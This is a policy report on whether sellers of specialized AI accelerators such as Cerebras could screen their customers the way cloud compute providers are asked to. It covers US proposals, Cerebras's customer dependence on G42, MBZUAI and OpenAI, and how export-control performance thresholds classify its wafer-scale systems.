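# Customer Screening by Sellers of Specialized AI Accelerator Systems

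## Rented compute, purchased machines and customer screening

Companies, universities and governments train and run AI models on accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of such models in bulk. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), but a smaller group of makers builds specialized accelerators, which are chips or systems for AI work that are not general GPUs. Examples include wafer-scale processors, single chips that each take up most of a silicon wafer, and chips designed for inference, which means running a trained model. Some of these makers both rent out time on machines that they or another provider run (hosted access) and sell machines that the customer installs in a facility it owns or controls (on-premises sales).

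Customer screening means finding out who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product, and refusing or reporting the business where needed. Banks have long done this and call it "know your customer", or KYC. For AI computing power (compute), the main US proposals put the duty to screen on firms that rent it out. It is harder to say whether a firm that sells the machines outright could do the same screening at the time of sale.

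### What a host sees and what a seller sees

A customer with hosted access opens an account, sends programs and data over a network, and pays for the time it uses, but never holds the machine. After an on-premises sale, the customer holds the machine and decides who may log in. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argue that nobody can recall a chip after export or govern its use, whereas a provider can restrict or shut off rented compute at any stage. The table shows the simplest case of each arrangement, with no service contract or remote connection after the sale.

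| | Hosted access | On-premises sale |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The account holder, whom the host can check again at any time | The buyer, at the time of the order |
| Payment | Repeated payments, so a change of payer shows | One payment or a few |
| Location | The machine's location for certain; the user's roughly, from network addresses | The delivery address |
| Workload | Chip type, hours and cluster size; seldom code or data | The buyer's stated purpose |
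| Resale | Partly visible, from account activity and questions to the customer | Invisible unless someone tells the seller |
| Refuse | Before and during use | Before delivery |
| Suspend | At any time | No direct means |
| Report | The customer and its continuing use | The order, and whatever the seller hears later |

Cloud contracts bar providers from looking closely at what a customer runs, and Egan and Heim note that some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data. Training and large-scale inference both use a great deal of compute, so a host cannot distinguish them by heavy use alone. It has to infer which one is going on from the type of cluster, the way the chips connect and the hours they run. A host's main advantages over a seller of machines are that it has a continuing relationship with the customer and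 can cut off access.

### Export controls and the rental route

The case for screening cloud customers arose partly from export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. Where the EAR require a license, the exporter must get BIS's permission before shipping the item. Later shipments between foreign countries, or transfers within one, can also require a license.

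The end user of an exported item is the party that finally receives and uses it, not a reseller or shipper along the way. A remote user works on the machine over a network and never possesses it. So a data center in Malaysia may be the end user of a server while a company in another country is the remote user of its chips.

Much also depends on what the exporter knew. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes both actual knowledge and awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness when a firm disregards facts it knows or deliberately avoids learning others.

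In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a firm providing computing capacity ships no commodity, software or technology to its user, so the service itself fell outside the EAR. Companies headquartered in China therefore appeared able to rent time elsewhere on the best chips, which they could not lawfully buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced US AI chips as operators there built data centers to supply compute to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips were probably also shipped on to China. BIS later targeted the rental route with a data-center rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 according to Holland & Knight's *Controls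 In The Cloud* (2026).

An older concern is that foreign hackers rent US servers, use them for theft or espionage, and move quickly to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers that keep no record of their customers' identities, so investigators with a legal demand find no records to collect. An executive order in January 2021 therefore directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. A second order, in October 2023, expanded the department's task to cover the training of large AI models.

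### The Egan and Heim scheme

Egan and Heim adapted the bank model to compute. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of US clouds, arguing that it would reduce US providers' market share and push China towards its own hardware or other suppliers. They preferred that providers identify their largest customers so that the government could restrict specific ones.

The scheme starts from a threshold. It counts the total number of arithmetic operations a customer uses, which a provider can estimate from its own bills:

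total operations = number of chips × hours of use × 3,600 × operations per second per chip

For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A provider that knows only the chips' peak speed can use the same calculation to get an upper limit, since chips seldom run at their peak.

Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold equal to the compute used to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which they estimated cost $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have met it then. They expected training requirements to keep doubling every six to 12 months, which would multiply them by between eight and 64 over three years, and they wanted the government to review the threshold regularly with industry. Because a customer's total builds up over time, the provider would set warnings at, for example,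 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would complete the checks before the customer reached the threshold, or end access at that point. The provider would know most such customers well before then, because an order for thousands of chips normally goes through a sales team.

Above the threshold, the provider would collect:

- the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, directors and tax number;
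- the name, birth date, nationality, address and identification number of key staff and of each beneficial owner, meaning a person who exercises substantial control or holds at least 25% of the company;
- an outline of what the compute is for and, where relevant, details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it.

The provider would check these details against government registries, watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, and keep records of the customers it had served or refused. It would report to the government any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile. The suggested signs include being on a US sanctions or export blacklist, strong ties to a country of concern, funding from an unclear source, and a request for far more compute than the leading models require.

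Banking also shows how reporting rules can fail. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston prompted them to comply. Customers then learned to split cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could likewise divide a training run among several accounts or providers. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to address this, though they concede that US antitrust law may prevent it.

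The scheme covers model development and leaves inference compute to later policy. A maker whose specialized accelerators are used mainly for inference could therefore have very large customers that never come near a threshold meant for training.

### The US proposal of January 2024

The US government published its own proposal for customer checks, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024. It would apply to US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. Providers would have to check the identity of foreign customers of any size, including those with trial accounts, whereas Egan and Heim had reserved full checks for the very largest customers. Providers would also have to report large training runs.

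Each provider would run a written Customer Identification Program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would obtain the customer's name, address, places of use, means and source of payment, email address and telephone number, and the names of any beneficial owners, again using a 25% ownership test. It would also log the network addresses from which the customer used the account. The program would have to state when the provider refuses an account it cannot verify, what limits apply while checks continue, and when it closes the account. The provider would keep records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. If it found that every owner of an account was a US person, the remaining requirements would no longer apply.

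A US provider would also have to make its foreign resellers run equivalent programs. It would have to certify those programs to the Commerce Department every year and end its relationship with a reseller within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had left faults uncorrected.

The reporting duty concerns any transaction that could let a foreign person train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. A provider with "knowledge" of such a transaction, as the EAR defines the term, would have to report it within 15 days. The report would include the customer's name, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of accelerator and the security around the finished model. The proposal doesn't specify how large a model must be; the department would set the technical conditions later.

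Some who commented on an earlier notice in 2021 argued that capable attackers would evade identity checks, and others expected foreign customers to leave for non-US providers. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, endorsed the aim but called the proposed measures ineffective. The evasion objection has some merit for small accounts, which anyone can open under a borrowed name, but it seems weaker for a customer that needs thousands of chips at once and must negotiate for them.

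The Bureau of Industry and Security took comments on the proposal until 29 April 2024, and it appears never to have become binding. Digital Policy Alert's regulation tracker, in its entry *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, lists the status as "processing consultation" as of the day comments closed. AGORA's database entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, describes the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Neither entry records a final rule or a withdrawal, but neither is recent enough to settle the proposal's status at the end of 2026. Part of its legal basis was gone by then. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) already refers to the "former" US executive order on AI, the October 2023 order on which the training reports were based. The identity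 checks rest mainly on the 2021 order.

### Developers that own their machines

Even if finalized, the rule would not have covered purchased machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to cover every service in which the customer does not manage or control the underlying hardware, including "bare-metal" rental, where one customer has a whole physical machine to itself. The rule would therefore have covered a company that rents an entire wafer-scale system in the maker's data center, but not one that buys the same system and installs it in its own building.

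Whether a sale leads to customer screening depends on the buyer. If a US cloud company buys the machine and rents it out, the company becomes the provider and must screen its foreign customers. If a foreign company buys the machine and rents it out from its own data center abroad, the scheme does not cover that company. The proposal also expressly excludes the foreign subsidiaries of US providers. A developer that buys the machine for its own use opens no account with anyone, so it could carry out a training run of any size without creating a transaction for a provider to report.

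Egan and Heim left room for their scheme to cover hardware suppliers and companies that use their own compute, and thought the president would probably have to grant new authority by executive order. Al Ramiah and colleagues go further, proposing know-your-customer checks on compute buyers, then verification of the hardware's location after the sale. Neither proposal is US law. Export rules place duties on the seller when a controlled machine leaves the country, but sellers have no comparable general duty to screen buyers for sales within the United States.

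### Three tests for a check at the sale

Moving customer screening from the rental to the sale makes sense only if the seller can do a fair part of what a host does. Three tests determine whether the seller can.

The buyer named on an order may be a reseller, or a data-center operator whose own customers will do the computing. A seller that verifies the buyer perfectly may therefore still know nothing about who will use the machines.

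A purchased machine can stay in service for years, during which the buyer may change owners, take on new customers, move the machine or sell it. A host that rents out compute can repeat its checks while the customer's account is open, but a seller needs some way to learn of these changes after delivery.

Before delivery, a seller can act on what it learns about a customer by refusing the sale, just as a host can refuse service. After delivery, the seller can report the customer to the authorities, but it can stop the use only if the contract or the machine itself gives it some leverage over the buyer.

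## How makers of specialized accelerators sell, and what they learn about the user

How much a seller learns about the people who use its machines depends a good deal on the terms of the sale. The best-documented case is Cerebras Systems, a Californian maker of wafer-scale processors and the computers that house them. Cerebras listed its shares in May 2026, so it has to publish its revenue, main customers and the outline of its largest contracts. According to its listing prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), Cerebras installs machines on the premises of customers concerned about data security and sovereignty, and serves others through the cloud.

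### Hardware and cloud revenue

Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020 but didn't open its inference cloud until August 2024. In 2025 the cloud brought in $152 million of the company's $510 million revenue, or about 30%, according to Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* (2026). By June 2026 the consensus among analysts was that cloud and services would overtake hardware that year, bringing in $542 million of $832 million in revenue, while hardware revenue would fall 19% to $290 million, according to Kansal's *Cloud growth to power two-thirds of Cerebras revenue in 2026* (2026).

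Later results allow a check on that forecast. The table uses what Cerebras calls core revenue, which excludes data-center costs passed on to customers and an accounting charge for warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) given to some of them. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from Cerebras' *Form 8-K* (2026) and those for the third quarter from Zacks Equity Research's *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth* (2026). For the fourth quarter, Cerebras expects $310 million to $330 million in all, according to *Cerebras Quartalszahlen* on the German investor site aktiencheck.de, and it expects cloud revenue to stay roughly flat. The fourth-quarter estimate therefore uses the midpoint of that range and the third quarter's cloud figure.

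| Core revenue, $ million | Hardware | Cloud and services | Cloud share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 358 | 152 | 30% |
| First quarter 2026 | 112 | 80 | 42% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 82 | 128 | 61% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 86 | 145 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter 2026, estimate | about 175 | about 145 | 45% |
| Whole of 2026, estimate | about 455 | about 500 | 52% |
| Whole of 2026, analysts in June | 290 | 542 | 65% |

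This estimate puts the cloud at about half of 2026 revenue instead of two thirds. The analysts came fairly close on cloud revenue, but they expected hardware revenue to shrink, and it looks set to grow by more than a quarter.

A shortage of data centers probably explains part of this. CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026) reports that Cerebras cannot add much cloud capacity until it has buildings with enough power, and that it lacked the capacity for a broad rollout of a faster OpenAI service. Customers that already have a suitable building can still take delivery of machines. Cerebras is therefore moving towards hosting more slowly than the forecast implied, and it has a reason to keep selling hardware as long as sites are scarce.

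The two revenue lines are also a rough guide to who runs the machines. According to Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, "cloud and other services" includes support contracts for machines it has sold and fees for running clusters in customers' own data centers. Part of that line's growth came from additional hardware at customers' sites. The cloud share therefore somewhat overstates how much compute Cerebras hosts itself.

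### The customers

Two customers in Abu Dhabi have provided most of Cerebras's revenue. In 2024, the technology group G42 accounted for 85%, according to PolicyRisk, which collects risk disclosures from company filings. In 2025, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) accounted for 62% and G42 for 24%, according to the website 7wData. The other 14% came from smaller business, government and cloud customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*. In the first quarter of 2026, MBZUAI's share was 63% and G42's was 11%.

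Cerebras reports the two customers as related parties in its accounts, meaning roughly that one can significantly influence the other or that the same party can influence both. This matters to anyone screening them, because together they brought in at least 85% of Cerebras's revenue in each of two consecutive years. G42's share fell from 85% to 24% between those years, which on its own would look like Cerebras was finding new customers.

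Billing addresses can also be misleading. In the first quarter of 2025, G42 and MBZUAI accounted for 88% of Cerebras's revenue, or about $88 million, yet Cerebras billed only $25 million to addresses in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Almost all the rest went to US addresses, so about $63 million of sales to the two Abu Dhabi customers must have carried a US billing address. The figures for both years fit a pattern in which G42 pays through a US address and MBZUAI through one abroad. They don't show whether the machines left the United States, but a seller would have to check who owns the buyer to know that G42 was a foreign customer.

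The number of machines is small. Kansal reports that 295,000 hardware units shipped in 2025, which would mean a price of about $1,200 each, far too little for a computer with a processor the size of a dinner plate. If the true figure is 295, each sold for about $1.2 million. At that volume, a maker could keep a separate file on every machine.

The newer customers are mostly US companies with their own users. In December 2025 OpenAI committed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity from Cerebras, for deployment from 2026 to 2028, with an option on another 1,250 megawatts by the end of 2030. The industry measures large blocks of compute by the electrical power they draw. Cerebras values the deal at more than $20 billion. Each block of service runs for three or four years, and OpenAI can extend it to five.

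Cerebras will run the initial capacity in its own cloud. Later capacity may run elsewhere, because the contract lets OpenAI choose how to take delivery, and Cerebras expects its mix of hardware and cloud revenue to depend on that choice. The contract also allows Cerebras to repay a loan from OpenAI partly in hardware. A customer that Cerebras screened as a remote user could therefore come to own the machines within the same business relationship.

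Amazon Web Services (AWS) signed an agreement in June 2026 that starts with a multi-year lease of Cerebras systems for its data centers and includes options to buy more. AWS should begin to offer inference on them in early 2027. Oracle plans to install Cerebras hardware in its data centers and launch a service in the summer of 2027, and Microsoft has signed a cloud agreement with Cerebras that should bring in revenue from the first half of that year. Under the Oracle and AWS arrangements, users will submit work through another company rather than directly to Cerebras.

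Customers can also reach Cerebras's own cloud inference service through intermediaries such as AWS Marketplace, Microsoft Marketplace, OpenRouter and Hugging Face, in which case Cerebras may know the intermediary better than the customer. Customers who reserve dedicated capacity generally pay for all of it whether they use it or not, so Egan and Heim's method of estimating a customer's compute from the bill would give only an upper limit. Customers who pay by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes, leave a much better record of use.

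### Four arrangements for placing machines with customers

Hosted access leaves the maker with some view of the user, however patchy. When the machine goes into someone else's building, what the maker learns depends on which jobs it still does there. Four arrangements cover most cases:

- an outright sale, in which the customer owns and runs the machine;
- a lease, in which the maker keeps ownership but the customer runs the machine;
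- a sale with an operating contract, in which the customer owns the machine and the maker's staff run it;
- a sale to a reseller, which passes the machine on to a customer of its own.

The table shows what the maker would normally learn from each job. A contract could change any of the entries, for example by requiring the customer to send usage reports.

| | Outright sale | Lease | Customer-owned, maker-operated | Sale through a reseller |
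|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site preparation | Address, power, cooling and planned size | The same | The same | What the reseller passes on |
| Installation | Who runs the site, if the maker installs | The same | The same, over a longer stay | Little, if the reseller installs |
| Software | Which versions the customer requests | The same | Accounts, running times and perhaps jobs | The name on the license |
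| Support | Faults the customer reports | The same | Faults as they happen | Faults the reseller cannot fix |
| Spare parts | Serial number and delivery address | The same | Which machine failed, and where | Perhaps only the reseller's address |
| When it stops | When warranty and support lapse | When the machine comes back | When the operating contract ends | Often at delivery to the reseller |

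Site preparation is the maker's best chance to learn where a large machine will stand. Cerebras systems need a data center with enough power and liquid cooling, so a Cerebras engineer can know a good deal about the building before anything ships. But the building may belong to a data-center company that rents space to several tenants, in which case the address alone does not identify the user. Customers without a suitable data center may put off an order or delay accepting it. The sale also takes time because the buyer must learn about an unfamiliar technology, test it and get the spending approved.

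After an **outright sale**, the maker's knowledge depends on what the customer chooses to tell it. Cerebras counts hardware as sold when control passes to the customer, generally at shipment, delivery or acceptance. Its software support contracts then run for one to five years. Cerebras also used $12.8 million of its warranty provision in the first quarter of 2025 and $3.0 million in the first quarter of 2026, so it has some contact with customers over repairs. A request for a part can reveal that a machine has moved, but a customer that wanted to hide a transfer could order parts to the old site and forward them.

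It is also hard for a maker to infer much when a customer lets its support contract lapse and stops contacting the maker, because the customer may have scrapped the machine, hired its own engineers or sold the machine to someone else. Many customers bought the machine to have this independence. Cerebras, for example, markets on-premises systems to organizations that want full control of their data and infrastructure, and such a customer has good reason to refuse a permanent connection to the maker.

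A **lease** helps the maker mainly because the maker still owns the machine. It has a financial interest in knowing where the machine is and expects it back at the end of the term. Anyone who diverted the machine would have to explain its absence, which makes leasing a poor way to get machines for resale. A lease does much less to identify users. AWS will hold the account records for the systems it leases from Cerebras, and Cerebras would learn who the users are only if AWS told it.

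Having the **maker operate** a machine that the customer owns comes closest to hosting. Cerebras sells this service for clusters in customers' data centers. The maker's engineers keep the cluster running, so they would normally see how busy it is, when new accounts appear and whether machines go missing. They can also notice a second company's staff logging in. The customer could still hide its data and the purpose of its work from them, much as a cloud customer can. It can also end the contract and run the cluster itself, which returns the maker to the position of an ordinary seller.

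A maker does not necessarily know more about customers who rent its hardware than about those who buy it. If it has staff at a buyer's site, it may well know more about how that machine is used than about a cloud customer who arrives through a marketplace. A rule that assigned screening duties based on who owns the hardware would not account for this.

A maker learns least about the user when it sells through a reseller. The reseller may take the order, prepare the site, install the machine and answer support calls, all of which would otherwise put the maker in contact with the user. It may also treat its customer list as a trade secret, because the maker could use it to sell to those customers directly. The maker can ask who the end user is before it ships, but it depends on the reseller for the answer. A cloud company such as Oracle keeps the machines in its own data centers and sells only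 time on them, so Cerebras can be fairly sure where they are even though it doesn't know the remote users.

G42 has filled several of these roles. It used the machines and also helped Cerebras build Condor Galaxy, a series of supercomputers for national and regional AI projects. Sacra's *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42* describes G42 as launch customer, deployment partner and market maker at the same time. In such a case, the name on the order would have been correct but would not have shown which projects the compute was for.

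The table's entries would differ for other makers. In 2025, Tenstorrent offered some of its AI accelerator cards, which fit ordinary computers, on its website for around $1,000. Someone who buys one card needs no special cooling or visit from an engineer, so the maker learns little more than a name, a means of payment and a delivery address. Google has mostly rented out its accelerators, called TPUs, through its cloud, so it can learn what a cloud host learns about its customers. It would learn much less about customers who had TPUs installed in their own buildings.

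Groq, a maker of inference chips, announced in December 2025 that it had licensed its technology to Nvidia, the largest maker of GPUs, and that its founder was moving there. The license is not exclusive, so Groq can keep serving its own customers. But if Nvidia sells machines based on the technology, it deals with the buyers and is responsible for any screening.

### Whether few buyers make screening easier

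Cerebras sells perhaps a few hundred machines a year, after long negotiations and a good look at the site. Most go to two related customers, G42 and MBZUAI, and one careful investigation of the pair would have covered 86% of the company's revenue in 2025. Screening would seem to be easy for a company like this, especially compared with a bank that has millions of account holders.

Cerebras also has some practice in turning customers away. Several of its contracts, including OpenAI's, bar it from supplying named competitors of the customer. To comply, it has to check new orders against a list of names, and to do this properly it would have to ask who is buying through a reseller. This is much like checking orders against a government blacklist. Cerebras warns investors that these limits may lose it business with leading AI companies. It presumably accepted them because the contracts were worth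 more than the sales it gave up.

A company that knows a customer well may still be unwilling to refuse it. In the first half of 2024, G42 brought in 87% of Cerebras's revenue and 97% of its hardware revenue, according to Sacra, and it had committed to buy $1.43 billion of systems and services. If Cerebras had found something troubling about G42, acting on it could have ended the hardware business. No evidence suggests that it did. But an outsider could not have taken Cerebras's approval as strong evidence that G42 was an acceptable customer, because Cerebras had a strong financial reason to approve it regardless.

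Unpaid bills and customer deposits make it even harder for a seller to refuse a customer. At the end of 2025, MBZUAI owed 77.9% of the money customers owed Cerebras, so a dispute would have put those payments at risk. Some customers also pay for hardware in advance and can get refunds in certain situations. Cerebras held $354 million in customer deposits at that date, equal to about half of its $702 million in cash. A seller that discovers a problem after taking a deposit may have to find the cash to return it.

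To keep G42 as a customer, Cerebras gave it warrants in December 2025 and April 2026 for about 3.5 million shares at one cent each. G42 paid roughly $35,000 in total for shares that Cerebras valued at about $300 million, and Cerebras deducts that value from its sales revenue over the following years. A company in that position seems very unlikely to ask the same customer awkward questions unless the law requires it.

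Dependence on a customer gives the seller a reason to be careful. Cerebras needs a US export license or a license exception to ship its machines abroad, and it lists changes in the laws that apply to G42, MBZUAI or the United Arab Emirates among the risks to its business. It could lose most of its sales in a scandal over diverted machines. But this mainly encourages Cerebras to help its customer satisfy the government, and gives it less reason to look for problems that nobody else has noticed. The incentive is also much weaker for sales inside the United States, which usually need no license.

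### The review of G42's investment

G42 was both an investor in Cerebras and its largest customer. Its investment led to a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that examines foreign investments in US companies for national security risks. CFIUS can clear an investment, attach conditions or recommend that the president block it. The review delayed Cerebras's first attempt to list its shares.

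According to Sacra, Cerebras's dependence on revenue from the Emirates helped stall its listing, and the company then raised $1 billion privately and looked for cloud customers to reduce that dependence. 7wData reports that CFIUS cleared the way for the listing in 2025. Cerebras withdrew its first application to list in October 2025 and filed again in April 2026 with a more varied set of customers.

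The episode supports the worry about commercial incentives. Cerebras had been willing to sell almost everything to one buyer, and the pressure to change came from regulators and prospective shareholders. The change was slow because as G42's share of revenue fell, MBZUAI's share rose to replace most of it. Cerebras could show a broader customer base in 2026, but this consisted largely of contracts with OpenAI and AWS that had brought in little revenue so far.

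An investment review is a limited check on users, though. CFIUS examines what a foreign investor could control or learn through its stake in the company. It is not generally responsible for finding out who will log in to the machines the investor buys. The shares G42 received through its recent warrants carry no votes, which limits its influence over how Cerebras is run but not its importance as a customer. If G42 had bought the same machines without investing, CFIUS would have had no stake to review.

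### How the incentives changed in 2026

By late 2026 Cerebras could be more selective. Its cloud was short of capacity, and its pipeline of possible business had grown more than tenfold within months, according to Zacks Equity Research. A company with more demand than it can meet loses little by turning away a new customer whose ownership is unclear, because another will take its place. It loses more by turning away a large customer that has paid in advance or helped finance the factory.

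Cerebras now depends heavily on OpenAI. OpenAI's contract accounts for most of the $26.1 billion of work that Cerebras had agreed to do but not yet delivered at the end of September. OpenAI also lent Cerebras about $1 billion to build the capacity, and can demand immediate repayment of the balance if the agreement ends for any reason other than OpenAI's own uncorrected breach. It holds warrants for up to 33 million Cerebras shares, most of which it earns as Cerebras delivers capacity and OpenAI pays for it. Cerebras is therefore in no position to supervise OpenAI. Its dependence on Abu Dhabi may well fade, which will make it easier to refuse an order from there, but refusing OpenAI will be about as hard as refusing G42 was in 2024.

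Smaller makers may also lack the staff to screen well. Cerebras has told investors that it had too few qualified people in accounting, finance and operations, and weak controls over areas including inventory and data-center equipment. It is hiring to correct this. These problems concern financial reporting and led to no material error in its accounts, and they do not show that Cerebras lost track of any machine or failed to check a buyer. But a seller tracking its machines years after delivery would start from the same inventory records.

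## Which accelerators the export rules cover

A maker that wants to ship a machine abroad must first classify it by finding its entry in the EAR's list of controlled goods. The entry and the destination together determine whether the maker needs a license. The main entries for AI hardware are 3A090, for chips, and 4A090, for computers and components that contain those chips. The same criteria apply to specialized accelerators and GPUs, namely how much arithmetic they can do and the area of silicon they use.

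Chips made abroad seldom fall outside these rules. The EAR cover US-origin goods and many foreign-made goods that depend on US technology, software or tools. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it is extremely challenging to exceed the thresholds without them.

### The two measures of a chip

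The technical notes to entry 3A090 define total processing performance (TPP) as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can do, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of the computation an AI model needs. Data sheets normally count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. For most chips, TPP is therefore the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the input numbers.

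Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Halving the bit length often doubles the speed, which leaves TPP unchanged. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the rules use the highest value.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. The area includes only logic silicon made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type that advanced chips use. The two measures combine into these thresholds:

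| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip reaches 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Neither paragraph covers chips below 4,800 if the maker neither designed nor markets them for data centers.

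These thresholds date from October 2023. The original rule of October 2022 combined a TPP of 4,800 with a minimum speed for the links between chips, and Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China with slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then found that chips outside the rule could train models nearly as well as those inside it. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and added performance density, so that buyers could not simply assemble the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) amended the entry in April 2026 but changed only dates.

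Paragraph a covers the most powerful data-center chips. Under the 2023 rule, sellers need a license to export these to China and a longer list of countries that includes much of the Middle East. The requirement therefore applies to Cerebras's customers in Abu Dhabi. Paragraph b covers weaker chips that a well-funded developer could still use for large-scale training. BIS allowed sellers to ship these under a license exception, but required advance notice for shipments to China and other arms-embargoed countries. In January 2025, BIS extended the license requirement for paragraph a to the whole world (correction in the Federal Register, 2025). In May 2025, it announced that it would rescind the rule behind that extension and would not enforce it.

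### How a system inherits control from its chips

Customers rarely buy a bare chip. Entry 4A090.a covers any computer, electronic assembly or component that contains at least one chip meeting the limits of 3A090.a, and 4A090.b does the same for 3A090.b. Exporters who commented on the 2022 rule called this "see-through" control, because whoever classifies a machine has to check the chips inside it.

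Many servers also have encryption functions, which have their own entries in the list. To cover these servers, BIS first applied the chip limits to anything "identified elsewhere" in the list, but exporters complained that they could not tell which classification to use. The 2023 rule instead added a ".z" paragraph to nine other entries. For example, a server with encryption functions and a controlled chip is classified under 5A002.z and needs a license on the same grounds as a machine under 4A090.

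Entry 4A090 covers a computer if any single chip in it exceeds the thresholds, whatever the chips' combined performance. It therefore covers a desktop computer with one chip above the thresholds but not a cabinet with a hundred chips just below them. Other rules may still apply to the cabinet, such as the controls on supercomputers in China. When a license is necessary, applicants must state the total aggregated TPP of each item they want to export, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes the regulations.

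### Sparsity

Many of the numbers in a neural network are zero, or close enough that a developer can set them to zero. Some chips skip multiplications by zero, since the result is always zero. Their makers may advertise a "sparse" speed, which counts the skipped steps as if the chip had done them. The "dense" speed counts only the steps the chip carries out. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) treats the dense figure as the hardware's true performance, and notes that sparsity tends to make a network less accurate and takes extra work in training.

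The gap between sparse and dense figures depends on the maker. Nvidia's sparse figures are twice its dense ones because its method skips two of every four numbers, while Cerebras's sparse figures are ten times its dense ones.

Under the technical notes to 3A090, the TPP of a chip that can process both sparse and dense data is the dense value. A seller that multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length will therefore overstate the TPP of many chips. This error leads to needless license applications more often than to illegal shipments.

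### An Nvidia H100

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, in the version for large servers, gives 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, both with sparsity. Halving them gives dense speeds of about 989 trillion and 1,979 trillion:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The H100's TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. Its die area is 814 square millimeters, which gives it a performance density of about 19.4. It falls under 3A090.a on both counts, and any server containing one falls under 4A090.a.

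### The Cerebras CS-3 and CS-4

Cerebras launched the CS-3 in 2024 with one wafer and an advertised speed of 125 petaflops (a petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second). The CS-4 followed on 18 August 2026, and Cerebras (2026) lists it with three wafers and 750 petaflops of "AI compute", or 250 per wafer. Neither the announcement nor the product page, Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, mentions sparsity. But StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* labels both CS-4 figures as sparse 16-bit speeds, and ServeTheHome (2026) labels the CS-3's 125 petaflops the same way.

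The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* gives the dense speed of each new wafer as 25 petaflops. The wafer is the same design as in the CS-3, with the clock running twice as fast, so the older one should manage about 12.5 petaflops. The two counts at 16 bits are:

| | Advertised petaflops | TPP from the advertised speed | Dense petaflops | TPP under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
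| CS-3, one wafer | 125 | 2,000,000 | about 12.5 | about 200,000 |
| CS-4, each wafer | 250 | 4,000,000 | 25 | 400,000 |
| CS-4, three wafers | 750 | 12,000,000 | 75 | 1,200,000 |

The dense figure for the CS-3 is an estimate, and a second estimate is slightly higher. Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* put the previous wafer at 7.5 petaflops, and Cerebras claimed in 2024 that the CS-3's wafer was twice as fast. That would make it 15 petaflops, or a TPP of 240,000. By either estimate, one wafer has at least 40 times the TPP that brings a chip under 3A090.a, so the uncertainty doesn't affect its classification.

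The tenfold gap between the CS-4's advertised speed and its dense count does matter when a rule adds up the performance of several machines. The data-center rule of November 2026 has a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A single CS-4 would reach it at the advertised speed, but it would take ten on the dense count.

Sparse speeds also distort comparisons between makers. TechRadar's *The fastest AI chip in the world* equates a CS-3 with about 62 H100s, which implies two petaflops per H100, the chip's sparse speed. If dense speeds are used for both, a CS-3 equals about 13 H100s.

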